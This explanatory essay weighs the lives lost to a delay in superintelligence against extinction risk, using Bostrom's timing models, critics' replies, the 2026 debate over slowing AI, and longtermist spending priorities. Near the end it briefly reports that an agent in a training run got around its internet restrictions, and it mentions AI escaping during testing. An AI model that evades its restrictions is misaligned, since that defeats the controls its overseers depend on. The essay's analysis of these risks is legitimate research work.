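The answer depends on whether anyone alive today will live long enough to enjoy what an advanced civilisation could offer. If nobody will, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of us on average, or 320 billion years across eight billion people. Bostrom put a loss of that kind in roughly the same class as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but a donor might still do more good elsewhere, depending on her opportunities.

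He thought it would be overconfident, though, to put the chance that some living people will last that long below 1%, because technological forecasts have a poor record. The value of a 1% chance depends on how much vast resources could benefit one person. Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people of modest means, which suggests that the benefit would be small. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why further gains in these should stop being valuable. If they don't, the chance of living for billions of years outweighs everything else in a living person's prospects. Either extinction or dying of old age before the technology arrives would destroy that chance, so someone who counts only existing people must balance the two dangers.

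### What a year's delay must buy

A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. Suppose the technology would save everyone who lives to see it, unless it causes a catastrophe that kills them all. Let the probability of catastrophe be *p* if we launch now and *p*′ if we wait a year. Of the *N* people alive today, launching now saves *N*(1 − *p*) in expectation, and waiting saves 0.9925 × *N*(1 − *p*′). These are equal when

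*p* − *p*′ = 0.0075 × (1 − *p*′).

If little risk remains, a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the remaining risk is 50%, half that cut is enough, because half of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

On the total view, a far smaller reduction in existential risk would justify a year's delay. Bostrom's ratio of ten million years of delay for one percentage point of risk implies that a reduction of one part in a billion is enough. That ratio counts only lost time, so the table also shows the result of adding the 60 million deaths, with each counted as one life lost.

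| What counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.75 |
| The year's deaths against 5 × 10¹⁰ future lives (risk stays at 20% per century) | 0.12 |
| The year's deaths against 10¹⁴ future lives | 0.00006 |
| Lost time only, with a billion-year future | 0.0000001 |

If we count future generations but expect them to face a 20% existential risk every century, a delay needs to add about a sixth as much safety to be justified as it would if we counted only living people. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, it needs to add less than one ten-thousandth as much.

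The figure of 0.75 points also assumes a complete cure. If the technology prevented only a third of deaths, a 0.25-point cut in extinction risk would be enough to justify a year's delay. If it prevented all deaths but added only ten years to each life, the delay would lose 600 million years of life, while extinction would lose 320 billion. A cut of about 0.19 points would then justify the delay. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on the hope that the technology would make lives very long.

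### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this trade-off in detail for people alive today. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human, but he defines neither term precisely. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery but will certainly die without treatment.

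His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. The table shows the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

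| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97% figure is less informative than it looks because it comes directly from the ratio of 40 to 1,400 and applies only if the alternative is never to build the technology. A patient who could have a safer operation next year wouldn't accept those odds today.

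### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The expected years of life remaining, if the launch comes after *t* years, are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

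The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the length of life that follows. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400.

He then adds three refinements. He discounts future years at 3% a year, because people may value their own future less. He makes each year after a successful launch worth twice as much, because life may then be better as well as longer. And he gives extra life diminishing value, because a tenth century may add less than a second. Each row below keeps the refinements of the rows above it.

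| What people care about | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 10% | 80%, falling 10% | 50%, falling 1% | 80%, falling 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
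| With diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress can both favour an early launch. If people care only about years of life and the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years when the risk falls by 90% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone. Under the same assumptions, it is best to launch at once when the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting barely reduces it.

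Perhaps surprisingly, discounting makes people more willing to delay the launch, because most of what they could gain lies centuries away, while the years they could lose are close. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk therefore drops from 97% to 44%. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can favour haste, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

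The allowance for diminishing value is fairly mild. Bostrom takes it from health economics research, and it implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life. He notes that few people would accept a 50% chance. Many would surely refuse 40% too, so the last row may still understate how cautious people are.

Even a long wait leaves a large risk in these models. In the last row, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they launch when it is about 4%.

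The assumed death rate makes all these waits too short. A constant rate of 1/40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it means 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the true share of about 0.75%. Putting 0.75% into the formula raises the first entry in the table from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged during the wait. But the correction still changes this entry much more than most of Bostrom's refinements do.

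### A pause at the end

Safety research may go faster once there is a finished system to study, so Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once it is built, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

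In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and three years if it starts at 80%. If people could also shorten the five years before AGI, then at a starting risk of 20% they would do best to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom describes this strategy of building quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

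However, the lengths of these pauses depend mostly on his assumptions. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in his results because he assumes that progress slows down at those points. Nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make a finished AGI safer, or how long the rapid progress would last. He also assumes that all the danger from AGI comes at the moment of release, although a system could escape or fall into the wrong hands during testing.

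The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If new medicines had already cut the death rate to 1/1,400 by the time AGI arrived, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1. If nearly general AI doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would shrink from three years to 1.3. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate at that point would more likely be a rise, because new medicines need trials and take years to reach most people.

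In Bostrom's last model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, but they can test it. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so people launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom points out that testing helps only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

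### Who gains from haste?

People differ widely around these averages. A healthy 20-year-old can wait two decades at little risk, but most 85-year-olds would not live that long. Somebody who is poor or in constant pain has less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and Bostrom argues that on such a theory the launch should come sooner than his tables suggest, though he doesn't estimate how much sooner.

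Part of this argument depends on whether old people count as badly off. They have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

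Another view is that a life is more or less complete at about seventy, so later years add little. This would favour a longer wait, because young people could lose a normal lifespan while old people would gain little. Bostrom replies that old age looks unattractive now because it brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. Even today, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

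The argument about poverty is weaker, because it assumes that poor people would get the treatments. Bostrom leaves out most questions about who would benefit. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got 1,400 years of life, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 0.001%. Poor people still die of malaria for lack of nets that cost a few dollars, so there is some reason to doubt that they would get a cure for ageing quickly.

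### What living people care about

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He also objected that a patient decides about his own surgery, whereas here a planner seems to decide for him by adding up years. Bostrom replied that his analysis could inform a decision whoever makes it. He said that concern for elderly parents, which favours haste, may roughly cancel concern for children, which favours waiting. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue needs separate treatment, which he has left for later work.

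That omission has a large effect, because even modest concern for future generations is enough to turn an argument for haste into one for a long delay. Another commenter reran the simplest model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the chance that the launch ends human history would fall from about 19% to 6%.

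The commenter habryka went further and compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath. He said it implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He also thinks that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. This is a fair defence of studying the view, but habryka also complained, rightly, that the paper often drops the condition, as when it simply calls surgery the appropriate analogy.

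The comparison with surgery also overlooks that when one patient dies, everyone else lives on. In Bostrom's first model, the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the certain death of 97% of people counts the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. One critic pointed out that hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life, yet a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse for anyone who cares about posterity, because it probably leaves nobody alive. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to conclude from the model that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions.

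Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only way to defeat ageing. Ordinary medical research might do it within a few decades, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) might let some of today's dying wait. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but he considers the social obstacles to cryonics formidable, and longevity research has been slow so far. He added that AI short of full AGI might speed up longevity research, a further reason to pause late rather than early. He never estimates how likely progress on either is, and the case for hurry is much weaker for someone who thinks it fairly likely.

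Some outcomes could also be worse than death. A small group that controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, as one commenter feared. The worst result in Bostrom's models is a quick death, so they can't represent this danger. Including it would make a risky launch less attractive to living people, especially if they expected to live for centuries under such a regime.

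### Growth or longer life?

Charles Jones's earlier paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models whether to develop AI at all. In the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner tolerates far more total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

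Suppose, for example, that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of extinction then exactly cancels the benefit of 10% more consumption.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on *η*, the elasticity of marginal utility, which also measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 1, the planner runs it for 40 years, after which people are 55 times richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If *η* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. The planner stops earlier with the higher *η* because extra consumption soon loses most of its value.

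Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, because it adds new years instead of adding goods to the same years. Take someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts her own future at 1% a year. Her remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 undiscounted years. If AI halved her death rate, it would be worth about 67. She should then accept a one-time risk of death as high as 25%, even if she had no use for more money. The prospect of cures can therefore justify risks that the prospect of wealth can't, so how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how likely the cures are.

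### The argument over pace in 2026

In September 2026 this trade-off became a public dispute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. At the end of the month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

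A delay of one or two years is short enough that people alive today could want it for their own sake. Amodei puts the chance of AI turning out very badly at 25%. If we treat that as the risk of extinction, which overstates it, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk only to about 23.9%, a reduction of less than a twentieth, to be worth the deaths in the meantime. This holds even if AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths. Whether two years would achieve that reduction depends on how companies used the time.

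Developers who delay might use the time badly or lose their lead to competitors. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, drive the work into secret or military projects, or let faster chips accumulate so that progress is more sudden when work resumes. He prefers that a leading company use part of its lead for extra precautions, since such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer but might become permanent, and an international ban would be even more likely to do so.

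OpenAI also paused that month, the Press Trust of India reported, and stopped training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Bostrom would place the main pause later, between the completion of AGI and its wide release. The incident suggests that some of the danger arises before release, which strengthens the case for earlier pauses too.

The hope of cures gives people alive now, above all the old and the sick, a reason to want AI developed quickly. The danger that AI kills everyone is a reason for caution for both living people and future generations. Their interests diverge when the proposed delay is long. If the risk is 10%, living people would lose by waiting more than about 14 years for a complete cure for disease and ageing, even if the wait removed the risk entirely, because over a tenth of them would have died by then. For someone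 who gives the whole future full weight, Bostrom's 2003 ratio would justify a century's delay to lower the risk by one chance in ten million, provided nothing else went wrong during the wait.

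## What should come first once existential risk has fallen?

If the whole future gets full weight, no level of existential risk is obviously low enough. A society that had escaped the worst dangers would have to decide how much further to reduce the risk, and what to do with the money and effort it no longer put into safety.

### Three kinds of low risk

Humanity could reach existential security, Ord's term for lastingly low existential risk, in more than one way. *What is existential security* collects passages from *The Precipice* in which Ord supposes that humanity lowers the risk to 1% per century and holds it there. Humanity would then last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth in each later century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), it would have a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.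 A tiny constant risk is also safe enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1%.

Diseases show three ways a risk can be low today. The risk from flu is low between pandemics but will rise again. Smallpox is gone, and countries have stopped vaccinating their populations against it. Measles is rare in many countries only because parents keep vaccinating their children.

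The value of reducing existential risk now can depend more on the risk in later centuries than on the present risk. Suppose the risk this century is 0.01%. If new technology will raise it to 20% in every later century, surviving this century gives the world about five more centuries in expectation, so halving the present risk adds about nine days. If the risk will instead fall to one in a million per century, as in the low-risk case considered earlier, the same halving adds about fifty centuries. When risk is low but expected to rise, money should go towards reducing the later danger, because halving next century's 20% risk adds half a century.

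### When to stop buying safety

Suppose that a fixed sum can either halve the remaining risk this century or buy benefits for people alive now worth 0.01% of a century's value. At ten billion lives per century, those benefits equal a million lives saved, which would cost about $4 billion with bednets. If the risk is *r* and a safe future is worth *M* centuries, halving the risk gains *r* × *M*/2 centuries. It is the better buy as long as

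*r* > 0.0002/*M*.

If a safe future is worth a million centuries, priorities should switch once the risk falls to 2 in 10 billion. If it is worth only ten centuries, perhaps because other dangers remain, they should switch at 2 in 100,000. The table shows how many times a society that starts at a risk of 20% should make a sacrifice to halve its risk.

| Value of a safe future | Halvings at a fixed cost | Risk at which to switch | Halvings if each costs twice as much as the last | Risk that remains |
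|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 14 | 2 in 100,000 | 7 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 centuries | 20 | 2 in 10 million | 10 | 0.02% |
| 1 million centuries | 30 | 2 in 10 billion | 15 | 6 in a million |

If each halving of existential risk costs the same amount, a future 100,000 times as valuable justifies only about twice as much spending, $123 billion instead of $57 billion, because repeated halvings quickly make the risk very small.

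Safety usually gets more expensive as risk falls, because people take the easy precautions first, as astronomers did when they tracked most of the large asteroids. If each halving of risk costs twice as much as the one before and gains half as much, it is only a quarter as cost-effective. The switch to helping present people then comes after about half as many halvings as it would if each halving cost the same. But helping present people gets more expensive too. If bednets could keep saving lives at a constant price, the money for the fifteenth halving would save sixteen billion lives, twice the number of people alive. The best opportunities to help living people would run out long before that, which delays the switch.

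The rule also assumes that something other than existential risk limits the value of the future. In the constant-risk model, halving this century's risk is always worth half the value of a century. If the cost stays fixed, that is 5,000 times the present benefit, however low the risk has fallen. A society facing these conditions would never reach the switch unless costs rose or the sun eventually made the Earth uninhabitable.

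Nobody could directly observe whether risk had fallen to these thresholds. A century without catastrophe has a 99% chance if the risk is 1% and a 99.99% chance if it is 0.01%, so surviving one is hardly evidence of safety. People would have to estimate the risk from its causes, for instance by checking whether a dangerous technology now has a reliable defence. They might be able to tell 10% from 0.1% this way, but not 2 in 10 million from 2 in 10 billion.

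### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of longtermism that give different answers about what should come first once existential risk has fallen. On minimal longtermism, it is extremely important that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers direct far more resources towards existential risks from technology. That could be true even if the best opportunities ran out once the world spent, say, 2% of its output on them, after which ordinary priorities would return.

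Expansive longtermism includes three larger claims. The first is that there are many ways to greatly improve the far future, of which reducing risk is only the clearest example. The second is that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly all decisions that nearly everybody makes. The third is that this will probably remain true for decades, even if more than half of the world's output goes to long-term projects. On this view, reducing existential risk would only shift effort to the next long-term project.

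The evidence for the claim about many different projects is mixed. Greaves and Tarsney find that most of the projects with a fairly robust case reduce technological risk, sometimes indirectly, as better forecasting or avoiding great-power war would. Much of the long-term case for these projects would disappear with that risk. The most plausible exceptions are saving money for later generations and settling space. Starting settlement earlier could permanently enlarge civilisation, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Greaves and Tarsney are less sure about improving values and institutions, since people have pushed these in competing directions for thousands of years and no clear mechanism makes an improvement last. MacAskill is more hopeful, and sees more room to improve the future if humanity survives than to make survival more likely.

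One problem with the claim about everyday decisions is that most people cannot choose to spend on safety. A transport minister who tried to give the bus budget to AI researchers would face a legal challenge, and someone choosing breakfast does not have the option of negotiating an arms treaty. Greaves and Tarsney consider a reply, the "many levers" argument. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which has some effect on the far future. If that future is vast, even a minute effect on it could outweigh how much the person enjoys the meal. They find this argument suggestive but inconclusive. It works only if the stakes are astronomical and not merely large, and it is often unclear whether the effect would be good or bad.

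Greaves and Tarsney use a model to test how much money long-term projects could absorb. In it, the world spends its output on either safety or consumption. Both have logarithmic returns, so within each, every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed such a law for scientific knowledge, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that it holds more widely for problems of unknown difficulty. The world now spends 0.001% of its output on safety, about $1 billion a year, and the poorest people live on $500 a year, or 4% of the average. Suppose an extra dollar for safety does *k* times as much good as a dollar given to the poorest people. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is then *k* × 0.001%/4%, or *k*/4,000. The first and last rows below are Greaves and Tarsney's cases, and the others follow from the same formula.

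| Good done by a dollar for safety, compared with a dollar for the poorest | Best share of world output for safety | Consumption left per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% | $12,470 |
| 100 times | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 1,000 times | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 times | 71% | $3,570 |

The choice between minimal and expansive longtermism therefore depends partly on the same disputed numbers as the original argument. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the AI safety spending does about 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. If bednets are treated as no better than cash, that would justify spending half of world output on safety. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the spending does about twice as much good per dollar as bednets, and the best share of output to spend is 0.05%, or $50 billion a year. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, the model's best share would leave each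 person about a ten-thousandth of a cent a year, too little to keep anyone alive to work on safety.

Greaves and Tarsney consider the evidence for logarithmic returns far from conclusive. The model also has no date at which the danger ends. If safety lasts, a society could spend heavily for fifty years and then stop, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half its income forever.

Greaves and Tarsney also describe two ways a very large reallocation might look. In the first, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have little health care and no arts. In the second, focused safety work soon runs into diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to protect the future are good government, education and prosperity. Greaves and Tarsney think the first scenario is somewhat less plausible because people would burn out or rebel. This gives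 us reason to doubt that such a society could last, but it doesn't show that better government, education and prosperity would reduce risk by much. They leave open how quickly returns diminish and how much people alive now would have to give up under the best plan, and say they often lean towards different answers from each other.

### Keeping danger away

When risk is low only because society keeps spending on safety, maintaining that spending should come before almost anything else. Suppose that it takes 1% of each century's value and that the risk would return to 20% in any century without it. If the future is worth a million centuries, stopping for one century loses 200,000 of them in expectation. If the future is worth only ten centuries, stopping still loses two in expectation and saves a hundredth of one. A society can therefore be right not to spend more on halving the risk again,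 even though it would be wrong to cut its existing safety budget.

However, protection that uses up 1% of each century's value would, over a million centuries, use up the value of 10,000 centuries. Replacing it with protection that needs no upkeep, as eradicating smallpox removed the need for routine vaccination against it, could be worth nearly that much even if it made nobody safer. A secure society could take this on as a long-term project to raise later welfare rather than to reduce risk.

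Ord distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, which means lowering the risk of the next few decades, from protecting it, which means setting up lasting safeguards. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks lasting protection may be easier than it sounds, because the same knowledge and institutions can reduce risk across many centuries, and because humanity may eventually run out of new dangers to invent. *High risk, low reward* questions whether institutions founded today, or their successors, will exist millions of years from now. No single institution would have to last that long if each generation renewed what it inherited, but later generations might not do so. Success makes renewal harder, since voters who have never seen a catastrophe may doubt that the safeguards are worth paying for.

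### Time to decide what to aim for

According to *Existential security*, Ord's plan for humanity has three stages: existential security, then the long reflection, and finally the full realisation of human potential. You On AI Field Guide's *The Long Reflection* describes the second stage as a deliberate pause, potentially lasting centuries, in which people think carefully about what kind of future to build before they lock anything in. MacAskill has a related goal, viatopia, which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future without having to settle on a narrow picture of that future now.

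The reflection should come after security because a long pause can be dangerous while existential risk is high. A 500-year pause takes up only one two-millionth of a billion-year future, so a tiny improvement would make up for the lost time. But the pause could also prolong the remaining risk if it postpones steps that would have ended it, such as settling other stars. If that risk is 0.01% per century, the pause adds a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, and the reflection must improve the future by a thousand times as much as the lost time alone would require. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has only a one in three chance of surviving the pause, and the future would have to become three times as good to make up for it.

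Living people would not have to give up much for a long reflection. They could still cure diseases, build houses and get richer while they put off irreversible decisions, such as who owns the resources of other star systems. Enforcement is the bigger problem. If one group can claim those resources while everyone else is thinking, someone must be able to stop it for the pause to work. An authority that could hold back every government and company for centuries might itself be dangerous, and might decide how the reflection ended. People might also still disagree after 500 years, since philosophers have disagreed about the good life for much longer than that.

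Ordinary politics might be a better way to manage the far future. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that longtermists underestimate the usual liberal methods: free markets, with democratic governments to correct their failures. It compares longtermists to Marx, who identified real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, but wrongly concluded that society needed a radical transition. Wages are now far higher than in his time.

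One failed prediction is limited evidence, and unborn people can't spend money in markets or vote in elections. Liberal societies have also done well partly because they could notice and correct their mistakes, which is impossible after extinction. The argument is therefore stronger for a society that is already secure than for one in serious danger. A secure society could try different ways of living in different places and see which ones people preferred, as long as no early winner could make its own way permanent.

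### Saving for later

A society that is safe but unsure what to do could also invest its resources and let later people decide how to use them. Greaves and Tarsney set out this case, drawing on work by the economist Philip Trammell. Most donors are impatient, so they spend sooner than someone who counted all welfare equally would want. A patient donor to the same cause can offset this by saving. Saving can be right even if good opportunities become scarcer as the world gets richer, as long as the fund grows faster than those opportunities decline.

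For example, $1 billion spent on bednets today saves about 240,000 lives. Invested at a real return of 5% a year, it would grow to $131 billion in a century. If the cost of saving a life rose by 2% a year, to about $30,000, the fund would save 4.4 million lives, eighteen times as many. A 2% annual chance that a government would seize the fund, or that its managers would waste it, lowers the expected number to about 590,000. If that chance is above roughly 2.9% a year, spending now saves more lives in expectation. Greaves and Tarsney accept that such losses are a real danger, but think some more long-term saving would still be an improvement because donors do so little of it.

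An existential catastrophe would also stop the fund from doing any good. A 20% risk per century reduces the fund's expected benefit by only a fifth if it waits a century, which by itself is a weak reason to spend sooner. The stronger reason is that money for preventing this century's catastrophe is useless after the catastrophe. Spending now, while the risk is high and cheap to reduce, therefore protects everything that later donors might do. Once the risk has fallen, waiting looks better.

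But then it may never be time to spend. If waiting another century always multiplies the benefit by eighteen, each generation of managers has the same reason to wait as the last, and the fund never helps anyone. A whole society can likewise keep making sacrifices without ever enjoying the benefits, because some later good is always larger.

One solution is to spend a little every year. If each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good, a perfectly patient fund should pay out a share equal to the annual chance that it, or everyone it could help, will disappear. At a 2% chance, a $1 billion fund pays out $20 million in its first year. At the 0.1% hazard that Stern assumed, it pays $1 million. If existential risk has fallen to one in a million per century and nothing else threatens the fund, it pays $10. Under this rule, living people receive less as the future becomes safer.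 Dasgupta's model economy saved 97.5% of its income for the same reason.

As in that model, much depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. If *η* is 2 instead of 1, the fund in the example should pay out about 1.5% a year, or $15 million, even if nothing threatens it. The reward for waiting would also shrink once economic growth levelled off, but that could take many centuries and would do little for the people who wait in the meantime.

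### The welfare of living people

Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar argue in *What Would a Longtermist Society Look Like?* (in Greaves et al., eds., 2025) that concern for the far future wouldn't leave living people destitute. Even a state that cared about nothing else would spend heavily on its citizens, because people whose basic needs go unmet cannot do complex work, and unhappy people are less productive. Companies that aim only at profit give their staff good food and offices for the same reason.

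The argument supports looking after people only as far as they are useful. *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar* quotes the pair's admission that such a state might "choose not to fund palliative care" or long retirements. It would have equally little reason to help poor people abroad who contributed nothing to its projects. Hadshar has since become less confident in the argument, because AI might make human workers unnecessary. A state that didn't need its citizens' labour would lose this reason to look after them, so anyone who wants living people to be secure has to value their welfare for its own sake.

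The same response objects that a state with such distant goals would go wrong. Nobody can check for centuries whether it has helped the far future, so it would judge officials by things it could measure, as Soviet planners judged factories by tons of output. Officials who questioned the targets would lose promotion, and errors would build up. The response contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which produced results people could verify in the near term. The Soviet comparison is too strong for a programme that takes 1% or 2% of a democracy's output, and the response exempts limited concern for the future within institutions that can correct themselves. But the warning is fair for safety budgets, because an agency can claim success in every year without a catastrophe. The response recommends reviews at fixed intervals and public money for the agency's critics, and both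 would help to expose spending that protects nobody.

On minimal longtermism, improving present welfare needs no further goal to justify it once the good opportunities for safety run out. Preventing malaria, treating pain and reducing poverty become the best uses of money, and there is no longer a reason to postpone them. On expansive longtermism, space settlement or a larger fund may still come first. Mogensen's conclusion that utilitarians should put the long run ahead of today's poor would then still apply after the risk that first made it seem urgent had fallen.

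A limit on sacrifice, Parfit's alternative to discounting, would also prevent endless postponement. If each generation kept nine tenths of its income for people then alive, including the poorest, a larger future would change only how it spent the remaining tenth. The exact share is arbitrary, and some generations might have reason to give more in an emergency. A fund can follow a similar rule by paying out a set percentage every year. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets annually, which is more than the perfectly patient fund would pay at any of the risk levels considered above.
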